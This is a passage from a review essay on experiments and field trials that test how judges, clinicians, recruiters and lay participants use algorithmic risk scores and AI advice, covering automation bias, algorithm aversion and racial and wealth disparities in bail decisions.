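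Grgić-Hlača and colleagues seem to have found much less influence. They gave 103 participants 50 cases each from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. The advice was a yes or no from a model that participants knew was right 68 per cent of the time. Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6 per cent. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the figure at 7 per cent and call the effect modest.

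Participants already agreed with the advice in 71.7 per cent of cases, so they had no reason to change their answer. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to the model's answer 340 times (23 per cent). Yes-or-no answers also don't show partial shifts. Someone who raises her estimate from 20 to 40 per cent after seeing a score of 50 has moved two-thirds of the way to the score, but her yes-or-no prediction stays the same. Green and Chen's participants also had not made an earlier prediction that they might want to defend.

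Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that advice had more effect when it predicted no new crime. Participants switched to that answer 260 times and away from it 130 times, but they had far more chances to switch to it. When the model predicted no new crime, seeing the advice removed 210 of 1,149 disagreements, or 18 per cent. When it predicted a new crime, seeing the advice removed 80 of 309, or 26 per cent. By this measure, participants were, if anything, more willing to accept a prediction that a defendant would commit a new crime.

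The advice raised accuracy only from 60.2 to 61.6 per cent. It also made people more confident when it matched their first answer, although the match was weak confirmation because the model used much the same facts as they did. This resembles the double counting in Kong and colleagues' model.

A further experiment varied the pay, with 20 new participants in each condition. Paying people for correct answers did not make them follow the advice more, but paying them to agree with it raised the share of predictions they changed from 7.6 per cent to between 14 and 16 per cent. McLaughlin and Spiess's theory predicts more agreement when disagreeing carries a penalty, and here stakes of well under a pound per case were enough to produce it. In line with the threshold formula, participants also predicted new crimes 6.8 percentage points less often when false alarms were expensive and 10.9 points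 more often when misses were, even before they saw any advice.

### Lay people against the algorithm

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) tested whether COMPAS, a widely used commercial risk assessment, predicted reoffending better than untrained people. They gave 400 online participants short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, where COMPAS was in use. The descriptions included sex, age and criminal history but not race. Individuals were right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for majority votes among groups of 20 and about 65 per cent for COMPAS.

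Participants in that study learned after every answer whether it was correct, which no judge does. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and found nearly the same result under the same conditions. But on three other datasets the algorithms did better than people, and the gap was especially large when participants got no immediate feedback. Algorithms also did better when the descriptions contained more risk factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the strong performance of Dressel and Farid's participants a likely artefact of the design.

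Feedback is probably only part of the explanation. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues drew their 50 cases from the same set as Dressel and Farid, gave no feedback in their first experiment, and still found lay accuracy of 60.2 per cent. Another group that received feedback made nearly the same predictions. Of the 50 defendants, 24 had offended again, so people who guessed that about half would do so had little to learn from feedback about how common reoffending was. Feedback should help much more when the outcome is rare, because people who don't know that it is rare will predict it far too often.

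### Following advice that is wrong

To test for automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The aid was very reliable, but the researchers made it fail in two ways. Sometimes it gave no alert, and participants with the aid missed events that those without it noticed. At other times it recommended the wrong action, and participants often took it even though their other instruments were accurate and contradicted it.

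Skitka's report for NASA from the same research programme, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives figures for the missed events. On six events where the aid failed, people without it responded correctly 97 per cent of the time and people with it 65 per cent. Across all events, people with the aid did slightly better, at 88 per cent against 83 for those without it. An airline or a hospital would need to know how serious those failures were before deciding whether to use the aid.

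Five experiments published in July 2026 added the option of not answering. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose the questions because the AI system in the experiments nearly always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without access to the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

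When answers carried no reward or penalty, people without the AI were right 27.5 per cent of the time and people with it 9.2 per cent. The AI must therefore have led some people to give wrong answers when they would otherwise have been right. In the experiment that asked participants how confident they were, those not paid for accuracy gave an average rating of 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

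Marcoccia and colleagues then paid people 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In the version that reminded people of this before every question, those with the AI consulted it less and declined to answer more often. They still declined only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for people without the AI. Based on the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, people with the AI would have lost about 36 cents over six questions, and people without it about 3 cents. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

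Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was wrong. But the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions on which the AI failed. With equal rewards and penalties, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above one half, and someone whose past experience with AI was good could reasonably have believed that the chance was that high. The experiments show how harmful a mistaken belief about an AI's reliability can be. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they do not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

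### Aversion and appreciation

Other experiments have found people rejecting good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well business students had done, based on their application files. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and errors. Everyone then chose whether to rely on the model or on human forecasts. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. People lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after the same mistake.

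Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then received advice. Everyone received the same number, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

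Differences in what the participants knew and what they had to choose between explain much of this conflict. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and those in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments were also fairly willing to use the model before they had seen it perform. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another person's. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

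The identity of the human adviser probably matters too. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by Dietvorst and his colleagues, cites studies in which people gave more weight to forecasts from experts than to forecasts from algorithms. The human advice in Logg and colleagues' photograph task came from other ordinary participants. The follow-up also found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

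A judge has professional experience, compares the score with her own opinion and may remember defendants whom the tool got wrong. All three should make her more averse to using it, although seeing errors does not always have that effect. In one of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiments, participants learned the true outcome after each case, and for some of them most of the early advice was wrong. Those participants were no less willing to follow the advice afterwards. With only 20 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The participants also knew from the start that the model was wrong about a third of the time, so its mistakes should not have surprised them.

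### Using the same score differently for different people

Green and Chen's 2019 experiment also tested whether participants used the score the same way for Black and white defendants. When the score was lower than people's unaided estimates, it had almost exactly the same influence for both groups. When it was higher, participants moved 68 per cent of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54 per cent for white defendants. Green and Chen called such differences "disparate interactions".

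The gap was small in percentage points. Scores above the unaided estimate raised participants' risk estimates by an average of 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This difference was not statistically significant when Green and Chen compared averages for each defendant, but a difference of similar size was significant in a separate analysis of individual predictions.

A clearer gap appeared in how participants departed from the score. They went above it in 30 per cent of predictions about Black defendants and 22 per cent of those about white defendants, and below it in 29 and 37 per cent respectively. Race did not explain these departures once Green and Chen allowed for other facts about the defendants. Participants tended to go above the score for people with more arrests, convictions and missed hearings, and Black defendants in the data had more of these on average.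 The score already reflected those facts, so participants were counting them twice. An agency could therefore find a racial gap in overrides even if its staff never thought about race, and hiding a defendant's race from them would not remove it.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) studied whether people in the Netherlands follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the group of the person being judged, a pattern they call selective adherence. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert and decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew. The results differed between the three samples.

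| Sample | Automation bias | Selective adherence |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | Not found | Not tested |
| 904 citizens | Not found | Found, for algorithmic and human advice alike |
| 1,345 civil servants | Not found | Not found |

Only the second sample of citizens followed the algorithm selectively, although people sometimes cite this work as evidence that officials do. Those citizens also followed a human expert's advice selectively, so the algorithm was not the cause. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually careful. Their training might also explain the difference, and we cannot tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

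The finding on automation bias is also narrow, because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested only whether people followed an algorithm more than they followed a human expert. People who trusted both too much would have shown no automation bias on this test.

### Better predictions, different decisions

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) examined how people decide what to do about a risk, which is a separate step from estimating it. Of their 2,140 online participants, some judged bail cases and others judged applications for government home improvement loans. Within each setting, a quarter of the participants estimated risks and the rest made decisions, with or without a score. Green and Chen separated the tasks because asking people to estimate a risk might make them give it more weight. They used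 the average estimate for each case as a stand-in for the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

The score improved the risk estimates in both settings, but it also changed how decisions depended on estimated risk. In the bail cases, each 10-point increase in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. People who saw the score were 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain a defendant at a perceived risk of 30 per cent, and 8.7 points more likely at 60 per cent.

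Detention fell slightly overall, but more for white defendants. Green and Chen estimated that the change in how people weighed risk widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 percentage points, from 5.6 to 7.5. They used a simulation because they had no group of participants whose risk estimates changed while their way of weighing risk stayed the same.

In the loan cases, the score lowered participants' average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent. The rejection rate stayed about the same, at 22.1 per cent without the score and 23.1 per cent with it, though many more applicants should have received loans if participants had kept weighing risk as before. Green and Chen conclude that the score made participants more averse to risk. They estimate that an applicant with a perceived risk of 30 per cent had an 8.7 per cent chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8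 per cent chance with it.

There is a less worrying explanation for the loan result. Most people rarely think about default in percentages, so someone who writes "40 per cent" may only mean that an applicant looks a bit risky. Participants could have learned from the score which numbers to write down without changing their impression of each applicant. Their decisions would then stay the same, and the analysis would record this as increased caution. Under either explanation, more accurate risk estimates did not lead to the extra loans that an agency might have expected.

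### The average over many experiments

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system and the two together did on the same task. People with AI did better than people alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

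Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. Combinations did worse on decision tasks than on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images.

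Comparing the combination with the better of people alone or the algorithm alone is somewhat unfair to the combination. In a small experiment, luck affects which of the two appears more accurate, so picking the better one afterwards favors the luckier one, an advantage the combined result doesn't have. This could explain part of the average loss of 0.23, but probably not the contrast between gains of 0.46 and losses of 0.54.

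Most of the bail experiments above belong to the less promising group, because they involve decisions or predictions and the algorithm is usually a little more accurate than the participants. Results also varied widely across the 106 experiments, so their average is a poor forecast for any one agency.

### What the vignettes leave out

In their re-arrest study, *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), Fogliato and colleagues caution that experimental results may not carry over to real decisions because online participants are not experts and only make predictions. Green and Chen reply in their 2021 paper that judges show many of the same biases as lay people, and that earlier experiments like theirs found behaviour similar to that of judges in real courts. These similarities are a good reason to take warnings from laboratory experiments seriously, but they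 do not show how large an effect will be in a courtroom.

The stakes are also tiny, and no bonus can reproduce a judge's fear of releasing someone who then kills. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, a participant with average earnings would have made about four cents more over the whole session by doing as well as the score. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by online workers and found that researchers often gave little explanation for how they set pay. Forty-seven of the papers described both a basic payment and a bonus, while 41 mentioned only the basic payment. Larger rewards might not change much, since paying for accuracy had no clear effect on reliance in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study and only a limited effect in Marcoccia and colleagues'.

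A more serious problem is that participants usually have no private information. Participants in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment saw the five facts the model used, plus the defendant's race and sex. They had no lawyer's remark or police account that might justify an override, so almost any departure from the score was likely to make their estimates worse. Such an experiment can show that people depart from a score without good reason, but not how they would behave if they had a good reason to depart from it.

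The short descriptions also make the task easier in one respect. Goel and colleagues object, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, that participants see only relevant facts in a consistent format, whereas judges must pick them out from police reports, victims' statements and other material. Judges may therefore predict less well than lay people in an experiment, and could gain more from a score.

Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline argue that an experiment can show that people decided badly only if the participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Participants needed to know how common the outcome was, how informative the advice was and how the researchers would score their answers. Hullman and colleagues reviewed a set of experiments and found that most of those claiming to show flawed decisions had not given participants this information.

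Participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment knew that the advice was right 68 per cent of the time, but they did not know that their own answers were right only 60 per cent of the time, or how often similar defendants reoffended. A participant who believed she was right 75 per cent of the time had a sensible reason to keep her first answer. Telling participants how accurate they were might have changed what they did, and the experiment would then have tested their use of the advice separately from their beliefs about their own accuracy.

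## Experiments with judges, doctors and recruiters

A radiologist may disagree with a risk score for reasons that an online participant could not have. She has read thousands of X-rays, and she may know the patient's history when the model used only the image. Experiments with professionals can therefore test whether people still use their private information well when they also have the tool's prediction.

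However, researchers still stage the cases, either taking them from old records or writing them, and the answers do not affect any patient or defendant. Researchers also choose how common the disease is and sometimes how often the tool is wrong. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they flag an abnormality when a reading list contains more cancers than usual. The warning is about AI systems that sort patients into lists by risk, but a researcher who puts extra cancers in a test set creates the same situation.

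### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past Stanford patients. The AI system, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and estimated the probability of each of several conditions from the image alone. Radiologists usually also have the referring doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, which can resolve ambiguities in the image. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

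Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the image alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the patient's history added, and with both. Most saw each patient only once. A group of 33 diagnosed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart, and another 35 diagnosed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. In these two groups, the researchers could compare each radiologist's diagnoses of the same patient with and without the AI.

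Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. This standard may slightly disadvantage the AI, because the panel members were human and had patient histories that the AI lacked.

The AI's AUC was still 0.85, higher than that of 78 per cent of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have reached 0.88. Giving radiologists the patient's history reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the panel's answers by 4 per cent, or about one percentage point from roughly 22. Giving them the AI's probabilities brought their answers 18 per cent closer to the AI's but did not significantly improve their accuracy on average.

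Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the X-rays, and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Hostility to the AI is also unlikely. The researchers told participants how well it had done in earlier tests and showed them 50 examples of its output, and only 16 per cent said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate.

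### Why the average did not rise

The AI made radiologists more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others, and the two effects cancelled out. Accuracy rose when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and fell when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also rose when radiologists had been unsure themselves, but fell when they had been confident that the condition was absent. Someone who used the predictions correctly would not become less accurate in any of these cases.

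Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to two errors. The radiologists gave their own evidence nearly full weight, but gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. This second error is the correlation neglect described in the section on theory.

A tool can mislead people even when they trust it too little. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20 per cent, and the AI's evidence taken by itself has a likelihood ratio of 4. The right answer is 50 per cent if the AI has detected something she missed, but still 20 per cent if it has only detected the shadow she already noticed. With the weights the researchers estimated, she would say about 30 per cent in both situations, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

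The researchers also used their theory to sort the radiologists' assessments by the AI's predicted effect. In 25 per cent of them the theory predicted a benefit, and the AI brought the radiologists' probabilities 9.5 points closer to the panel's answers. In 22.5 per cent, treating the AI's evidence as independent would move a radiologist in the wrong direction, and the probabilities ended up 4.2 points further away. For the rest, the theory made no clear prediction, and the probabilities ended up 3.2 points further away. Averaged over all the assessments, these effects almost cancel out.

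About 48 per cent of the radiologists improved with the AI, but neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which ones would. Agarwal and colleagues report that Daniel Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which reanalysed their data, found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy well. That makes sense, because a radiologist has to know how accurate she is to tell when to defer to the AI.

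### Who should read which X-ray

Agarwal and colleagues infer that radiologists and the AI should mostly handle separate cases. At each level of the AI's probability, they compared the AI alone, the radiologist alone, and the radiologist with the AI. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

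For cloudy patches on the lung, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs enough, radiologists should decide about 51 per cent of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, radiologists were more accurate if they saw its prediction, but the AI alone was even more accurate. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate if they did not see its prediction.

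This division of work is a response to the errors radiologists currently make. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more patients should go to a radiologist who has the AI's prediction. The calculation also considers one condition at a time. An X-ray may be clear for one condition but doubtful for another, and a radiologist who has to open it for the second saves little time by skipping the first. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they received only the cases that were difficult for the AI.

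People's behaviour may also change as they use a tool for longer. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed a hospital system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the AI's positive findings at first and 12 per cent by the second year, a change that an experiment lasting a few sessions would miss.

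### Mammograms with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used planted errors rather than real ones like CheXpert's. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a BI-RADS category, part of a standard system for classifying breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

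When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced ones and 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The inexperienced group had been interpreting mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years. That group had only five members, so it is uncertain how much experience protects against wrong suggestions.

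All 27 radiologists had suggestions throughout, so the fall in accuracy measures the difference between receiving correct suggestions and receiving wrong ones. This overstates the harm that wrong suggestions do compared with having none. Suppose an inexperienced reader would have been right 65 per cent of the time on her own. Correct suggestions would then have raised her accuracy by 15 points, to 80 per cent, and wrong ones would have lowered it by 45 points, to 20 per cent. The 60-point difference between those results includes the benefit of correct suggestions as well as the harm of wrong ones.

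In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which has the missing comparison, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Inexperienced readers were the easiest to mislead in both experiments, but the aneurysm study had only nine readers, so one or two unusual people could change the result for a whole group.

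### How the share of wrong advice changes the verdict

The share of wrong suggestions that researchers plant can determine whether reliance looks harmful. The table below shows what overall accuracy would be if 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, based on the accuracy rates that Dratsch and colleagues measured for correct and wrong suggestions. The 30 per cent column matches the 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 in their experiment. The 65 per cent accuracy for a reader without suggestions is invented, as above.

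| | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced reader with suggestions | 74% | 62% | 50% |
| Moderately experienced reader with suggestions | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Very experienced reader with suggestions | 79% | 71% | 64% |
| Inexperienced reader without suggestions (invented) | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Following every suggestion | 90% | 70% | 50% |

When 10 per cent of the suggestions are wrong, the calculation for the inexperienced reader is 0.9 × 79.7 + 0.1 × 19.8, or about 74. The suggestions help her by 9 points, but she would do better by following all of them, so her main fault is relying on them too little. When 50 per cent are wrong, she responds to right and wrong suggestions exactly as before but does 15 points worse than she would alone, and a researcher would conclude that she relies on the tool far too much. She breaks even when close to 25 per cent are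 wrong.

In practice she would probably change her behaviour if she found out that half the suggestions were wrong. But people in these experiments seldom have time to find out, and Dratsch and colleagues' readers began with ten correct suggestions in a row. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the figures cannot be applied directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. The counts in the aneurysm study imply that half the scans had a false AI finding, so the study belongs in the right-hand column of the table.

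Planted errors can also differ from real ones in the kind of case they affect. A working model tends to fail on difficult images, where the reader might have been wrong anyway. If researchers attach a wrong suggestion to an easy image, they create an error that the reader would almost never have made alone, so following it does more harm. Planting errors is still a good way to measure what happens when a tool fails, but not how often it will fail on a hospital's own patients.

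### Wrong advice from a working model

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test may miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts made their estimates first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers used a working model's predictions without altering them. These were highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

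The advice reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To count overturned answers, the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right without it followed a wrong prediction to the wrong side of that cutoff. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong followed a correct prediction to the right side. Following the AI across the cutoff therefore introduced slightly more errors than it corrected, even though the average error fell.

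The 7 per cent rate is a share of all 560 estimates made with the AI, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. An answer could not be overturned in those cases, so the rate among the remaining cases must be higher. However, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, and no group in this experiment did the task twice without help.

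Time pressure did not make these reversals more common. There were 19 in 280 estimates with the countdown and the same number without it. But the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Because there were so few cases, Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. They did find that reliance rose significantly under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a measure similar to weight on advice. A countdown only crudely reproduces the pressure of a pathologist's working day, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

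More experienced experts relied less on the AI, which protects them from its mistakes but also means they miss some of its good advice. As a group, the experts seemed to distinguish good predictions from bad ones. They gave the prediction a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. These figures probably overstate their skill, because someone whose first estimate was badly off is likely to come closer to the truth on a second look, and therefore closer to a good prediction, even if she never sees that prediction.

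### Errors that follow a pattern

A model can also be wrong about the same kind of patient every time. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model, and others came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over.

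The clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. Explaining the predictions did not significantly reduce the harm. If these effects held in a hospital, AI would stop improving clinicians' overall accuracy once about one prediction in five was biased in this way. Below that share, overall accuracy could rise while patients over 80 received worse diagnoses.

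Clinicians can also resist bad advice when they classify a case but follow it when they decide on the patient's care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee doctors on breast images with AI risk estimates, some of which were wrong. The wrong estimates did not significantly reduce the trainees' accuracy in choosing a BI-RADS category, but they made the trainees' care recommendations significantly worse. In 19.4 per cent of the cases where trainees chose the right category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed their care recommendation to fit the estimate. An experiment that measured only the choice of category would have missed most of this harm.

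### Judges and defendants' wealth

In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2020), Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 judges a written case and randomly varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the case included a risk assessment.

| Defendant | Chose imprisonment without risk information | Chose imprisonment with risk information |
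|---|---|---|
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |

The risk information made judges more lenient towards the affluent defendant and harsher towards the poor one. The average imprisonment rate across the two hardly changed, at about 53 per cent, so a court that checked only that rate would have concluded that the assessment had no effect.

One possible explanation is that risk information shifts judges' attention from blame to future crime. Judges may consider poverty a reason for mercy when they think about blame, but a sign of danger when they think about future crime. This would be a disparate interaction based on wealth instead of race, and it would arise even if the risk assessment treated poor and affluent defendants identically.

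If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 85 judges. With groups of that size, a 15-point change in one row is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce, but the contrast between the two rows is much harder to attribute to chance. The bigger limitation is that the judges sentenced a defendant on paper, and wealth could matter more or less in a real hearing.

### Recruiters and a better tool

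Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) tests the theory that people put in less effort when a tool is better. He asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications for mathematical ability. The applications came from people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he could check each assessment against a real score. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had one of two AIs, which he described as right about 75 per cent and about 85 per cent of the time.

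Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, as the theory predicts. The management scholar Ethan Mollick reports in *Co-Intelligence* that they followed the AI blindly and made worse decisions than recruiters with the weaker AI or with none. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated each group's accuracy from the paper's results and found much smaller differences.

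| AI available | Recruiters' accuracy | AI's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Weaker AI | 75.4% | 75% |
| Better AI | 74.4% | 85% |

On these figures, recruiters with the better AI did slightly better than those with none and only one point worse than those with the weaker AI. They cannot have followed it blindly, because then they would have been right 85 per cent of the time. To score 74.4 per cent, they must have rejected at least 10.6 per cent of its recommendations, or nearly five of the 44. They read less carefully but still overrode the tool, usually when it was right. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people do this because they want to contribute something to decisions they are responsible for.

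The evidence that recruiters decided better with the weaker AI depends on a different measure, which accounts for their confidence in each decision. Collins notes that the advantage on that measure was only just statistically significant. He also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. One AI was described as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the other as performing "well" and making "some". If the wording caused the loss of effort, an employer could avoid it by describing a good tool more modestly.

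Collins draws the more radical conclusion that recruiters should be taken out of simple prediction tasks like this one. His figures support this for predicting test scores from a written application, where the better AI alone beat every group of recruiters by about ten points. But employers usually hire for more than mathematical ability, and a recruiter's judgement of an applicant's other qualities could not have raised accuracy in this experiment.

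## Field trials that randomise who sees the score

A recruiter who rates a staged application knows that nobody will gain or lose a job because of her answer. Field trials avoid this problem by changing what staff see while they decide real cases. The trials randomly assign each new case to one of two groups. Staff can see the score for cases in only one group, and otherwise they work as usual.

As in the laboratory experiments, random assignment isolates the effect of the score. The two groups in a field trial contain different cases, but randomisation should give both about the same mix of dangerous and harmless ones, and should also balance differences that aren't in the records.

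Randomising who sees the score doesn't show why people responded to it. Staff may have learned something from the score, or seeing it may have reminded them to read the file more carefully. These trials also have no group in which the algorithm decides, usually because the law requires a person to do so. Any comparison with the algorithm alone therefore needs extra assumptions. Someone who sees scores in half of her cases may also apply what she learns to the other half, which would make the score's effect look smaller than it is.

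### One judge in Wisconsin

The Dane County bail trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court employees calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, and prosecutors could not influence them. Imai et al. and Ben-Michael et al. both analyse interim data on 1,891 people, about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled. Ben-Michael et al. present their results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

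The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a person go home on a signed promise to return to court. In the data Imai and colleagues published, the judge gave a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the PSA and 705 of 948 cases with it. The 5.6-point rise in agreement with the recommendation therefore seems to reflect harsher decisions in some cases and more lenient ones in others, with almost no change in the overall share of signature bonds.

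Accounts of the trial differ on how many judges took part. Ben-Michael and colleagues refer to "judges" in places, but they also state that the same judge decided the cases in both groups, and Grimon and Mills describe the trial as a study of one judge. It is safest to assume there was only one. We can therefore learn a good deal from the 1,891 cases about how one person used the PSA, but very little about how judges vary. Another judge might follow the tool far more often or ignore it, and the papers' margins of error do not account for this variation.

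### Counting errors that nobody can see

A false negative in this trial is a signature bond followed by a new arrest, which appears in court records. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have avoided arrest on a signature bond, which no record can show. This is the selective labels problem again, but random assignment can get round it when the aim is to compare the two groups.

About the same share of people in each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge either gave these people a signature bond, and the records show a success, or imposed cash bail, which makes them false positives that the records don't reveal. If the share of visible successes is one point higher in one group than in the other, its share of false positives must be about one point lower. Imai and colleagues report counts that illustrate this.

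| Result | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |

With the PSA, the judge's false negatives were 1.1 points lower and false positives 0.7 points lower. The margin of error on the combined difference is about 7 points either way in this simple calculation, so chance could easily explain the result. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for defendants' characteristics, also found no significant change in errors.

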